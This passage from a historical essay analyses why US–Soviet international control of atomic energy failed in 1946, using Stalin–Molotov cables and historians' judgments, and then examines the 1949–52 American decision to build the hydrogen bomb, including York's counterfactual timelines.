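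On 31 December 1946, ten countries voted for a report based largely on the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but it almost certainly took place in the UNAEC. Wu describes ten members of the UNAEC approving the report before it went to the Council. Twelve countries also took part in the vote, and the Council had only eleven members. When Truman accepted Baruch's resignation a few days later, he praised a result of "ten to nothing, with two states abstaining" as a tribute to the plan's fairness. But the vote meant little without Soviet consent. The Security Council sent the matter back to the UNAEC in March 1947, and the talks continued without result until November 1949.

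### Who had to show their cards first

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed most deeply about staging, the order in which the parties to an agreement give up information, facilities and weapons. Neither could accept the order the other proposed without taking a large risk at the start.

The consultants had not wanted to write about stages because they thought a schedule full of precautions would reveal distrust of the Soviet Union and give the plan what Wu's source calls a "made-in-America stamp". Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush argued that the United States had sent most of its army home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces in Europe. The US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946 and had about 1.4 million left by the end of June. Bush said that if Washington gave up its bombs all at once, the Soviet Union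 would be militarily superior the next day. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out in detail so that Americans could see how they would stand if someone double-crossed them.

The consultants gave in and added a section that made the survey of raw materials an early step, because the Authority could do nothing without it, but left the transfer of American bomb plants to later negotiation. The plan therefore specified the step that demanded the most of Moscow without settling the one Moscow wanted most. Within weeks, I. F. Stone, a journalist at *The Nation*, warned that the whole effort might fail over timing, because the Americans were asking for an immediate concession in exchange for a distant one.

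Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce and a former vice president, objected to the plan from inside the government. In a letter of July 1946, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace 1946), he told Truman that the atomic talks were heading for deadlock and asked him to negotiate a treaty with "a definite sequence of events". He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The Americans had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Yet Washington wanted to see both Soviet cards before deciding whether to go on playing.

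Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 4 to the Soviet Union, compared with no agreement. Suppose that if it opens its mines and laboratories and the agreement then collapses, it loses 6, because its rival has learned its weaknesses and kept the bombs. Let *p* be the chance, in Moscow's estimate, that the agreement will reach completion. The expected value of accepting is

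4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6,

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.6. A Soviet government that thought completion 50 per cent likely would refuse, even though it preferred a completed agreement to none. Its refusal would look to Americans just like the refusal of a government that wanted no agreement at all.

By the same calculation, different terms might have changed the answer. If the opening stage had required less, such as a survey of a few declared mines, the loss from a collapse might have been only 1, and a 20 per cent chance of completion would have been enough. An early American concession worth 3, which the Soviet Union could keep whatever happened, would have halved the loss from a collapse and lowered the required chance to about 43 per cent (3 divided by 7). The United States could also have tried to raise *p* by committing to dates.

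Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up little in the early stages, so it could abandon the process partway through and lose almost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto." Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked when the Americans would destroy their bombs. The answer was that this would happen at the stage when the safeguards clearly gave everyone security, which set no date and left open who would decide. The majority plan gave that decision to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), where the Soviet Union and Poland had two of the twelve votes.

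Congress gave Moscow another reason to estimate *p* as low. In July 1946, during the talks, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which banned exchanging information with other countries, even on industrial uses, until it declared that effective safeguards existed. The Act allowed an international agreement to override it, but Congress would have to approve that agreement too.

Wallace overstated his case in one respect. The American delegation had proposed that the treaty set the order and timing of the stages, including when atomic weapons would become illegal, so the United States was not openly reserving the right to decide these as it pleased. But it never proposed a schedule, and Soviet negotiators had only a promise that there would be one.

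His argument also applies to the Gromyko Plan, with the roles reversed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a completed agreement was worth 4 to the United States too, and that destroying its bombs without getting working controls would be a loss of 12. It should accept only if it thought the controls were at least 75 per cent likely to follow. Soviet delegates admitted that nothing guaranteed an agreement on control after the one on disarmament. Truman told Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm, which was reasonable given the Soviet proposal. A workable sequence would have had to split both sides' largest concessions into small steps and alternate them, and neither government offered one.

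The quarrel between Wallace and Baruch ended any chance of discussing this calmly in Washington. Truman had asked his cabinet for their views, but in a private note of 17 September, now in the Truman Library (1946), he recalled telling his staff that Wallace had sent him "a great political document". The letter became public the same week, and Truman demanded Wallace's resignation on 20 September. In October Baruch called Wallace's account of the plan "misinformation or complete distortion", and Wallace blamed the deadlock on Baruch's "stern and inflexible" position, according to the editors' notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*.

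### The dispute over the veto

Baruch defended his veto clause by arguing that an agreement without certain punishment would give people a false sense of safety. The Acheson–Lilienthal scheme would warn the world that a country had begun to make bombs, but it provided for no response, and he thought Americans should know how little a warning would do. He told the United Nations that no state should be able to break a solemn promise about atomic weapons and then protect itself with a veto, and stressed that he wanted to remove the veto only for this purpose. In October he answered the complaint that this infringed sovereignty by saying that every treaty limits sovereignty somewhat, and that states accept the limits freely because they benefit from them.

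Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues had unanimously opposed the idea when Baruch's team met them that spring. They agreed that their plan was only a warning device, but argued that absolute security was unattainable and that sanctions were unworkable in the political conditions of 1946. Baruch also consulted the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Dwight Eisenhower, who headed the army, and Chester Nimitz, who headed the navy, both had doubts. Walter Lippmann, the leading American columnist on foreign affairs, thought Baruch was wrong to make an issue of the veto. So did Wallace, who called the issue irrelevant, according to the newspaper report *Wallace Again*.

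The critics were right about the most important case, a Soviet seizure of the Authority's plants on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union could have vetoed Security Council action, but the United States and its allies could still have threatened or gone to war. Removing the veto would have let the Council vote for war, and the same countries would still have had to fight it, with legal backing but no extra troops. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore judge that removing the veto would probably have had no strategic value.

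The clause would have mattered more for smaller countries. It would have stopped a permanent member from using its veto to protect an ally that was building a secret plant. Baruch could have limited the clause to such cases or left enforcement to a later stage, but he treated penalties as essential.

Baruch's position was also awkward because the United States had strongly supported the veto a year earlier, during the negotiation of the UN Charter, so that other countries could not order its forces into action without its consent. He was now asking the Soviet Union to give up the same protection in a Security Council where it had few allies. On 19 June, Gromyko directly attacked only one part of the American proposal, the removal of the veto, and he could present that attack as a defence of the Charter.

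Dropping the clause probably would not have saved the talks, because Gromyko also condemned international ownership as "thoroughly vicious" and rejected the proposed inspections as an attack on sovereignty. Still, Baruch spent much effort and goodwill on a provision that would have added little to American security.

### What American officials wanted

The people who wrote the first version seem to have been sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the writers believed the plan could work and thought it the most realistic way to deal with atomic energy. The records of their meetings support this. The writers argued against adding stages because stages might offend the Soviet Union, which they would hardly have done if they had wanted the Soviet Union to reject the plan.

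Baruch's motives are harder to determine. He may have wanted a plan with his own name on it, protection for the United States in case the Soviets cheated, or a larger role for private companies. At least one historian thinks his plan was a propaganda ploy from the start. But he also insisted on penalties in private meetings, where there was no audience for propaganda, so he probably believed in them. He did not bargain, although he called the plan a basis for discussion in his opening speech. The Department of Energy reports that American officials never considered concessions on its main parts, the Authority and the staged transfer. They disagreed among themselves only about the veto.

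Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost what hope it had and was negotiating mainly for public effect. If they are right, the talks in the second half of the year did not really test whether a deal was available. That supports claim (b), that nobody seriously tested this, at least on the American side. Soviet motives need separate treatment, though the introduction to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggests that Stalin did not necessarily want an agreement either.

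Many officials also expected to keep the monopoly for a long time. In 1945 Bush and James Conant, another scientific adviser, estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, but Groves said twenty, which Conant called "highly unsafe". In December Groves told a public meeting that the bomb was a problem for their grandchildren. Byrnes told Baruch's team that the Russians did not seem to know much about atomic energy. He based this partly on Conant's visit to Moscow, where Conant had learned nothing about the Soviet programme, which Byrnes took as a sign that there was little to find.

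Wu thinks these estimates influenced American policy but admits it is difficult to say how much. They certainly changed what the monopoly was worth in a negotiation. If Groves was right, the United States could refuse every compromise in 1946 and still have the only bombs in the early 1960s. Bush and Conant's estimate, which the Soviet test of August 1949 bore out, meant that the monopoly would end within about three years, perhaps before a cautious transfer to the Authority was complete. If the American government believed Bush and Conant, it had good reason to offer better terms while it still had a monopoly to bargain with.

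## Whether Stalin would have accepted any plan in 1946

Better American terms could have produced an agreement only if there were terms Stalin would accept. Soviet diplomats had little freedom on atomic questions, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Stalin largely decided them himself. During the Cold War historians had to infer his reasons from speeches and newspaper articles, but they can now read some of his private correspondence. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center in June 2020, discusses cables from Stalin's personal files, most of them from the last three months of 1946. For much of that time Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, was at the United Nations in New York and Stalin was on holiday in Sochi, so they had to write down what they might otherwise have settled in conversation.

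### What Stalin and Molotov wrote to each other

By October the Soviet delegation had spent four months opposing the American plan without explaining how anyone would check on a ban. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Atomic Energy* (1946) reports that in August Gromyko called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated and argued that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria that it was conducting a "passive defense" and that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. He urged a more active line.

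The memorandum is evidence that an informed adviser saw the gap in the Soviet plan and felt able to tell Beria. But Skobeltsyn was recommending a better way to argue, and he trusted the American plan no more than Gromyko did. Zaidi and Dafoe quote his prediction that any controlling organisation would be "in reality, probably… American".

Molotov did not immediately take the advice. In *Cable Nos. 97-98* of 27 October 1946, he asked Stalin to approve four points for a speech to the General Assembly. They called for a general reduction of armaments, with a ban on atomic weapons as the first task, and did not mention control. Stalin agreed. In the speech, on 29 October, Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Yet the day before, Stalin had told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Holloway suspects that Skobeltsyn's memorandum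 influenced Stalin's statement.

On 7 November Molotov proposed a fifth point. It called for permanent international control under the Security Council, with "special inspection bodies" to make sure that states reduced their armaments and did not use atomic energy for military purposes. He explained in *Cable No. 198* (Molotov, 1946) that he was proposing it because the American press was "bombarding" the Soviet plan for containing nothing about control. He added that the Soviet Union would have to submit more specific proposals if the Assembly adopted the point, so he had evidently not decided what the inspectors would do.

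Stalin replied on 9 November under the name Druzhkov, which he used in these cables. In *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (Stalin, 1946) he accepted the idea but wanted inspection of armies to stop once states had reduced them, because after that it was "not to our advantage". He wrote that control of the atomic ban, however, "can and should be constant". He also thought it better not to submit a Soviet proposal on inspection. Molotov could instead attach the American one to his own four points and call the result a Russian-American proposal.

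This cable is the best evidence that Stalin might have tolerated some atomic inspection. He was writing in cipher to his own foreign minister, so he had little reason to pretend, and the kind of inspection he described as harmful was not the atomic kind. However, he did not write what atomic inspectors would be allowed to see. A commission that visited a few declared plants would have intruded much less than the Authority the Americans proposed, which would have controlled the uranium itself. Permanent control of a ban would also have constrained the United States first, since it alone had atomic bombs. And Stalin gave up nothing by approving general words about inspection in an Assembly resolution.

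The next exchange between Molotov and Stalin is a reason for caution about all these drafts. Molotov had divided the fifth point into two commissions, one for armaments and one for the atomic ban. In *Cable Nos. 423-424* (Molotov, 1946) he suggested leaving out the words showing that the armaments commission would be temporary, because they would make the Soviet position easier to criticise, and said he could raise the matter later in the Security Council. Stalin replied "I agree". The concealment concerned armies rather than atomic bombs, but both men were clearly willing to word a proposal on inspection to mislead the people who would vote on it.

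On 30 November the United States submitted its own draft resolution on arms reduction. In *Cable Nos. 512-515* (Molotov, 1946), Molotov recommended accepting it as a basis, with changes. He wanted to add the two commissions but was ready to drop them "as a last resort". He called the wording on the ban on atomic weapons the most important. He was also surprisingly flexible on the veto. He wrote that a government could refuse to sign a convention it disliked, but once the convention was in force no country would use a veto and all would have to observe it. He qualified this with "if such a convention becomes a fact at all". In *Incoming Cable No. 2209* (Stalin, 1946), Stalin accepted the American draft as a basis and advised Molotov to drop a clause meant to delay reports on troop numbers. He called the clause "too transparent" and did not want to give "the partners" an easy victory.

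On 4 December Molotov told the Assembly's political committee that the veto would not apply to the work of control and inspection. The British delegate welcomed this as an important concession. But four days later Molotov's deputy, Andrei Vyshinsky, insisted that the commissions would be subsidiary organs of the Security Council and follow its rules, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). The Soviet Union could therefore have vetoed the rules, even if it could not have vetoed a particular inspection. The British proposed that the commissions act independently of the Council. The Australians thought Vyshinsky had instructions to concede nothing. Neither Molotov's cable nor his public statement dealt with punishment, which was the subject of Baruch's veto clause.

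On 14 December the committee unanimously adopted a resolution that included most of Molotov's wording. The fifth point thus became part of the bargaining over an Assembly resolution, which could recommend inspection but could not send inspectors. Delegates could agree on the text partly because they read it differently. The Australian delegation to the United Nations took it to mean that control had to begin at the same time as any ban, unlike in the Gromyko Plan, and complained that Australia's allies were too ready to accept "ambiguous and plausible compromises". The Soviet order of steps hardly changed afterwards. In November 1948 a directive to the Soviet delegation still said that quotas for atomic production would be useless without a ban on the weapons, according to the Wilson Center collection.

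### The case that no deal was possible

The strongest evidence against a deal is how hard Stalin was pursuing his own bomb. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he set up a Special Committee to build it, which a Wilson Center publication describes as directly subordinate to him. According to Holloway in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the Soviet project employed perhaps a thousand people early in 1945, and its leaders asked for about 400 more in May; by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way, most of them in mining and construction. In January 1946, five months before Baruch spoke, Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. Officials called the bomb "Problem Number One" even though the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and destroyed much of the country.

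The American plan would also have begun with a survey of raw materials, and uranium supply was the Soviet project's weakest point. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough uranium. During 1946 it discovered large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in its occupation zone in Germany. The survey would have shown foreigners how much uranium the Soviet Union had and how heavily it depended on mines outside its borders. Softer terms on bombs or vetoes would not have removed this difficulty, because any serious system of control had to keep track of uranium.

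Stalin also seems to have felt little need for an agreement. In Holloway's account, he did not expect the United States to attack, since it was sending its soldiers home and its people were tired of war. He expected another great war in twenty or thirty years, caused by rivalry among the capitalist powers, with Germany and Japan strong again. He invested in rockets, radar and jet engines as well as the bomb so that the Soviet Union would be ready. Bohr had hoped that the size of the common danger would bring governments together, but Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to "frighten people with weak nerves".

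Holloway thinks Soviet policy aimed to build a bomb as quickly as possible and to prevent the United States from gaining any political advantage from its own. The Gromyko Plan served both aims. If the Americans had accepted it, they would have given up their bombs before anyone had agreed on how to check what Soviet scientists were doing, and if they refused, as they did, they would look like the side that wanted to keep atomic weapons. The plan would have made sense either as an opening bid or as a way to expose the American offer with no expectation of an agreement, and its text alone does not settle which it was.

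Inspection thorough enough to catch cheating might also have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, since inspectors who could find every secret plant would learn where to drop the bombs. Political scientists call this the transparency–security trade-off. The danger was real. Zaidi and Dafoe report that American generals, including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force during the years of the US nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Soviet leaders could also fear that letting foreigners travel freely through the country would weaken their control. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given Washington enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its existence.

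About forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", which seems to settle the question. Few people were better placed to know, although Stalin did not explain himself to his diplomats.

### The case that nobody tested it

Even a Soviet government that wanted a fair agreement might have rejected the Baruch Plan, which required it to take most of the early risk.

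Suppose, with invented numbers, that before June 1946 an observer gives a 10 per cent chance that Stalin would accept some workable plan. If he would accept none, he is certain to refuse Baruch's. If he would accept a fair one, he still has a 90 per cent chance of refusing Baruch's, because it is so lopsided. When the refusal comes, the observer should lower the estimate from 10 per cent to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9 per cent.

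The refusal has taught the observer almost nothing. The case against a deal therefore has to rest on other evidence.

For a similar reason, the Soviet bomb programme is weaker evidence than it seems that Stalin would have refused any plan. A ruler would have built a bomb whether he meant to refuse every plan or hoped for a fair one but didn't expect to get it. The United States kept making bombs while it proposed to give them up, and few historians treat this alone as proof that the Acheson–Lilienthal Report was insincere. The urgency of the Soviet programme shows how badly Stalin wanted a bomb while the Americans had one, but it is weaker evidence of what he would have done if they had begun to give theirs up.

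Gromyko also recalled that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If this was why Stalin refused, a convincing American offer might have changed his mind. But he might have wanted the bomb whatever Truman intended, and Gromyko did not distinguish between these possibilities.

American officials did little to find out whether Stalin would accept a plan. Holloway notes that between Hiroshima and the start of talks in June 1946, the two governments arranged to set up the UNAEC but did not discuss what the bomb meant for them. On 20 November 1946, with the UNAEC's report due in six weeks, the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, asked to meet Stalin. He wanted to tell Stalin about his conversations with Truman on atomic control and report Stalin's views back to Truman, who, he said, attached great importance to the question. Dekanozov (1946), a Soviet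 deputy foreign minister, told Smith that Stalin was on holiday and passed the request on. A private conversation was a sensible way to learn what Stalin wanted, but Smith asked for it very late.

The timing in New York was also poor. Molotov announced his concession on the veto on 4 December. The next day Baruch presented the UNAEC with the proposals that became the majority's report, and the commission voted on them before the end of the month. American negotiators could have tested Molotov's statement by asking him which plants inspectors could visit, how often, and who would write their rules. Vyshinsky's behaviour a few days later suggests that the answers would have been disappointing, but they would still have been better evidence than the vote of what the Soviets would accept.

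The same criticism applies to Moscow, which never offered a sequence of steps in which it took an early risk. When Molotov proposed inspection, he left out the details that would have made the offer easy to test.

### Where the historians differ

Historians of 1946 disagree less than they would if they were split between blaming Stalin and blaming the Americans, as they are sometimes sorted. In Zaidi and Dafoe's account, none of the historians they draw on argues that Stalin would have signed the Baruch Plan. They rely on Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, Vladislav Zubok, and Holloway for Soviet policy, and mostly on Gregg Herken and Barton Bernstein for American policy.

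Craig and Radchenko provide much of the evidence that Stalin committed himself fully to the bomb after August 1945, did not fear an arms race and thought he could catch up. Holloway agrees about the commitment. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, he recalled that he began his research sharing Bohr's view and ended it thinking that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. But he believes that American conduct made a difference, and that the relationship might have been less poisonous if Truman had told Stalin plainly about the bomb at Potsdam in July 1945. He doubts that this would have led to an agreement, and even wonders whether Stalin would have heard the news as a threat.

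Zubok is more open to the possibility of a different outcome. He speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course toward the United States". He also suggests that American decisions, such as the abrupt end of wartime aid, may have hardened Soviet attitudes. He and the others disagree partly about how much of Soviet policy came from Stalin himself and how much from the Soviet Union's position in the world.

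Herken and Bernstein focus mainly on what Washington was willing to do. Herken describes officials who regarded the bomb as "the winning weapon" and a negotiator, Baruch, who supported international control only while it required no real American compromise. Bernstein argues that in 1946 American scientists put far more effort into keeping atomic energy out of military hands at home than into examining their government's plan for international control. These findings support the view that the United States did not make a serious attempt. They do not contradict Holloway, because Stalin could still have refused a better offer.

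The historians do disagree about the people and events that might have changed American policy. Craig and Radchenko think Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end of his. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that Roosevelt would have handled atomic diplomacy differently had he lived. Historians also dispute whether the discovery of Soviet atomic espionage did much to harden American policy, and Herken doubts that it did. Settling these disputes would help establish how avoidable the American mistakes were, but it would add little to what is known about Stalin.

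The historical record is incomplete. Holloway warned in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project in 1994 that the most important Soviet collections were still closed. Much more material has become available since, and he said in 2018 that it would change some details of his book but not its fundamental story. Even the newer cables cover only a few weeks, and in them Stalin and Molotov discussed how to word resolutions. Nobody was asking them for the least they would accept, so they had no occasion to write it down.

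### Whether failure was overdetermined

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure of international control was "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. They point to the staging problem, the transparency–security trade-off, weak support in Washington, Stalin's opposition, growing tension between the two countries and muddled policymaking. Better-informed and more orderly diplomacy would probably not have been enough, in their judgment. They think success would have required something far more drastic, and they list five possibilities:

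- The Soviet Union accepts a junior position in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in 1945.
- The two countries' interests in Europe and Asia conflict much less.
- They have equal conventional and nuclear forces, which makes an even bargain easier to find.
- Their leaders look much further ahead or fear an arms race much more.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by a preventive strike or by coercion.

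Some of the conditions on this list were closer to happening than others. Stalin was 66 in the autumn of 1945, and his death would not have required any change in the underlying political and social forces that Zaidi and Dafoe consider decisive. If his death could have opened the way to an agreement, the outcome depended a good deal on one man's health. The preventive strike does not belong on the list, because it would have imposed control by force rather than by agreement. The condition of equal forces is hard to reconcile with the view that the American monopoly was the best time to act, since the monopoly made the forces unequal.

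The number of obstacles is also weak evidence that agreement was unlikely, because the obstacles may have been linked. Suppose there were three, and diplomats had a one-in-three chance of overcoming each. The chance of overcoming all three was one in 27, or about 4 per cent, if the obstacles were independent, but one in three if the second and third would have disappeared along with the first. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the obstacles were interrelated, and that the structural ones tended to produce the confusion and the lack of support. A staging plan that both sides trusted might therefore have reduced several obstacles at once.

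Some of the evidence for the Soviet obstacles is thin, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they had little historical work to draw on. For their claim that Stalin opposed foreign missions, they cite Herken's book, a study mainly of American policy whose second edition appeared in 1988, before the Soviet archives began to open. In the cable of 9 November, Stalin accepted permanent atomic control at least in principle, which qualifies their claim without refuting it. The trade-off argument is also incomplete, because if Stalin did not expect an American attack, he may have feared giving away targets less than letting foreigners see how his country worked.

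Most of this does not change the practical conclusion, which does not need six causes if Stalin was determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans did. His conduct after Hiroshima, his expectation of a later war and the judgments of Holloway and Gromyko suggest that he probably was. It is fair to call a 1946 agreement "very unlikely to succeed". Calling its failure "overdetermined" is a stronger claim, because it implies that an agreement would have failed even if Stalin had been willing. The evidence for that mostly concerns American officials' reluctance to give up the bomb. They were reluctant partly because they distrusted Stalin, so they might have been more willing to deal with a different Soviet leader.

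Nothing from 1946 therefore supports claim (a), that a deal was available. The cables show at most that Stalin did not rule out atomic inspection in principle. Claim (b), that nobody seriously tested whether a deal was available, still holds for both governments. The United States offered one set of terms and would not bargain over its main parts, while the Soviet Union proposed inspection too vaguely for anyone to take it up. Serious questions would probably have led to a refusal, but it would have been useful to know that reasonable terms had been refused.

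Claim (c), that avoidable errors made a deal less likely, holds only in a weak form. The American promise that set no date, the quarrel over the veto and the long silence before June 1946 all gave Stalin reasons to refuse. But they mattered only to the extent that he, or someone who might have replaced him, could have been persuaded, and in 1946 that chance was probably small.

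## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

The first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949, ended the American monopoly. An American plane picked up radioactive debris from the test over the North Pacific in September, and within weeks officials in Washington were arguing about a far more powerful weapon, the superbomb. Neither country had one or knew how to make one, so an agreement not to build it would have avoided the hardest problem of 1946, which was getting countries to hand over bombs, plants and mines.

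An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. The superbomb would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. The superbomb's power had no natural limit, because designers could always add more deuterium, which cost only cents per gram. Igniting the deuterium was difficult. According to *In Any Light* (1989), by the historians Peter Galison and Barton Bernstein, physicists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory worried as early as 1944 that deuterium would lose heat too fast to burn. Tritium, another form of hydrogen, would make the deuterium easier to ignite but was extremely hard to produce.

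Few people were working on the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Edward Teller, its most persistent advocate, recalled that only three senior physicists, including himself, had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for about eleven months in all. After the Soviet test, Teller and the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez campaigned for a much larger effort. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, also campaigned for one. Lawrence and Alvarez warned Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviet Union might already be ahead.

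### The advisers' report of October 1949

The Commission put the question to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October, and all opposed an all-out effort to build the superbomb. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. Lawrence and Alvarez had counted him among their supporters, so the full committee was less united than the eight who met.

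The eight committee members supported other work on nuclear weapons. They recommended making more material for atomic bombs, adapting the bombs for battlefield use, and continuing work on the "booster", an atomic bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to increase its efficiency. They also estimated that a concerted effort had "a better than even chance" of producing the superbomb within five years. Critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties to hide a moral objection. The physicist Herbert York replies in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee could hardly have been more positive, given what anyone knew at the time.

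The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the weapon. They called it a potential "weapon of genocide" and argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could retaliate against a Soviet superbomb attack about as effectively with atomic bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example. Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, could not see why Stalin would follow it, and neither Oppenheimer nor Conant gave him a good reason.

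The other two members were Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, and I. I. Rabi. They condemned the superbomb even more strongly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they also wanted the president to invite other countries to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop it. The committee's report described the American commitment as conditional on the Soviet response. In 1954 Fermi told the board reviewing Oppenheimer's security clearance that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

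None of these positions had been settled for long. Fermi had recommended work on the superbomb in 1944, opposed it in late 1945 and urged it again from early 1947. Oppenheimer wrote to Conant on 21 October 1949 that it "would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", nine days before he signed the statement that the superbomb should never be produced.

### Why the pledge did not need inspectors

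The Fermi–Rabi pledge depended on the committee's finding that neither calculations nor any experiment short of a full explosion could show whether a design would work. The committee expected that many tests might be necessary. A country that broke the pledge would therefore have to set off an explosion hundreds of times more powerful than the one American aircraft had just detected from outside Soviet territory. Fermi and Rabi thought it "highly probable" that other countries would notice, even without any control machinery.

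This was a much smaller request than the inspection demands of 1946. The Soviet Union would not have had to admit foreign inspectors, so it would not have faced the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspectors looking for cheating also find targets. Both sides could have continued theoretical work, so neither would have fallen far behind if the other broke the agreement.

A government that wanted to cheat could have done the theory and built a device in secret. It would then have had to either test the device, which would expose the violation, or rely on a weapon that might not work. A single successful test would still have put it ahead. The pledge could not prevent such a test, but the test would warn other countries, and Fermi and Rabi thought that warning would be enough because the United States already had a stock of atomic bombs.

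Fermi and Rabi's statement did not settle whether the pledge would allow boosters, which also burn fusion fuel. The committee wanted to test boosters in 1951. If the pledge allowed them, the Soviet Union could have learned about fusion by testing larger and larger ones. A ban would have forced the United States to give up a programme that both men supported. A limit on the size of explosions might have been easier to enforce than a limit on fuel, but nobody worked out the terms.

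### Truman's decision

The Commission split three to two against the superbomb, and Truman referred the matter to Acheson, the defence secretary Louis Johnson, and David Lilienthal, who now chaired the Commission. By 19 January 1950 a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff had largely persuaded Truman. The Joint Chiefs argued that a Soviet superbomb without an American one would be "intolerable", and that an American decision not to build one would not stop anyone else.

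On 31 January the three men brought President Truman their recommendation to go ahead. The meeting lasted seven minutes. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described it in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, and everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

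Truman asked whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. A yes was enough to settle the matter if the only alternative was for the United States to give up the weapon alone. The Fermi–Rabi proposal raised the question of whether the Soviet Union would hold back if the United States did too and each could detect the other's tests. Nobody put that question to Truman, and the officials who prepared papers for his three advisers did not study it. Bundy found no sign that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea further.

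In Congress, McMahon was pressing for the superbomb, but in the autumn of 1949 he also directed his staff to study the weapon in relation to international control, according to the foreword of a report by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950). However, the study did not come out until 1950, and Truman wanted to decide before newspaper stories turned a secret question into a public argument.

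### York's calculation of the risk

Truman and the Joint Chiefs assumed that waiting was dangerous. York, who worked under President Carter on a treaty to ban nuclear tests, tried to measure the danger by comparing actual events with two imaginary histories. In both, the United States follows its advisers in 1950 and builds no superbomb, while the Soviet Union ignores the example and goes ahead with its own.

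York began with the actual dates. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested Mike, its first true superbomb, which released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), about a thousand times as much as the first atomic bombs. That same month it tested King, an ordinary atomic bomb of half a megaton, developed partly in case fusion failed. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 got some of its energy from fusion but was probably less powerful than King. York does not count it as a superbomb, because it used a large amount of atomic explosive to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel. In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested its first device that worked like Mike.

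In York's imaginary histories, the Soviet test of August 1953 alarms Washington and starts an American crash programme. The real programme took about 33 months from Truman's decision to the Mike test. York estimated that the same pace would have led to an American test in April 1956. He thought the programme would probably have gone faster, perhaps finishing by September 1955, because the booster tests would have given physicists real data on fusion and because electronic computers had improved greatly since 1950.

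| | What happened | York's "most probable" alternative | York's "worst plausible" alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American half-megaton atomic bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| Soviet bomb partly powered by fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
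| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| Result | United States ahead by three years | United States ahead by roughly one to three years | United States between two months ahead and five months behind |

The two alternatives differ only in the date of the Soviet superbomb. York thought it would probably have come later without the Mike test, which showed Soviet physicists that a much better design existed and may have given them clues in its fallout. British scientists learned the key to the design from debris from the 1955 Soviet test, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). That makes York's suggestion about fallout plausible, though it does not show that Soviet scientists learned the same thing from Mike.

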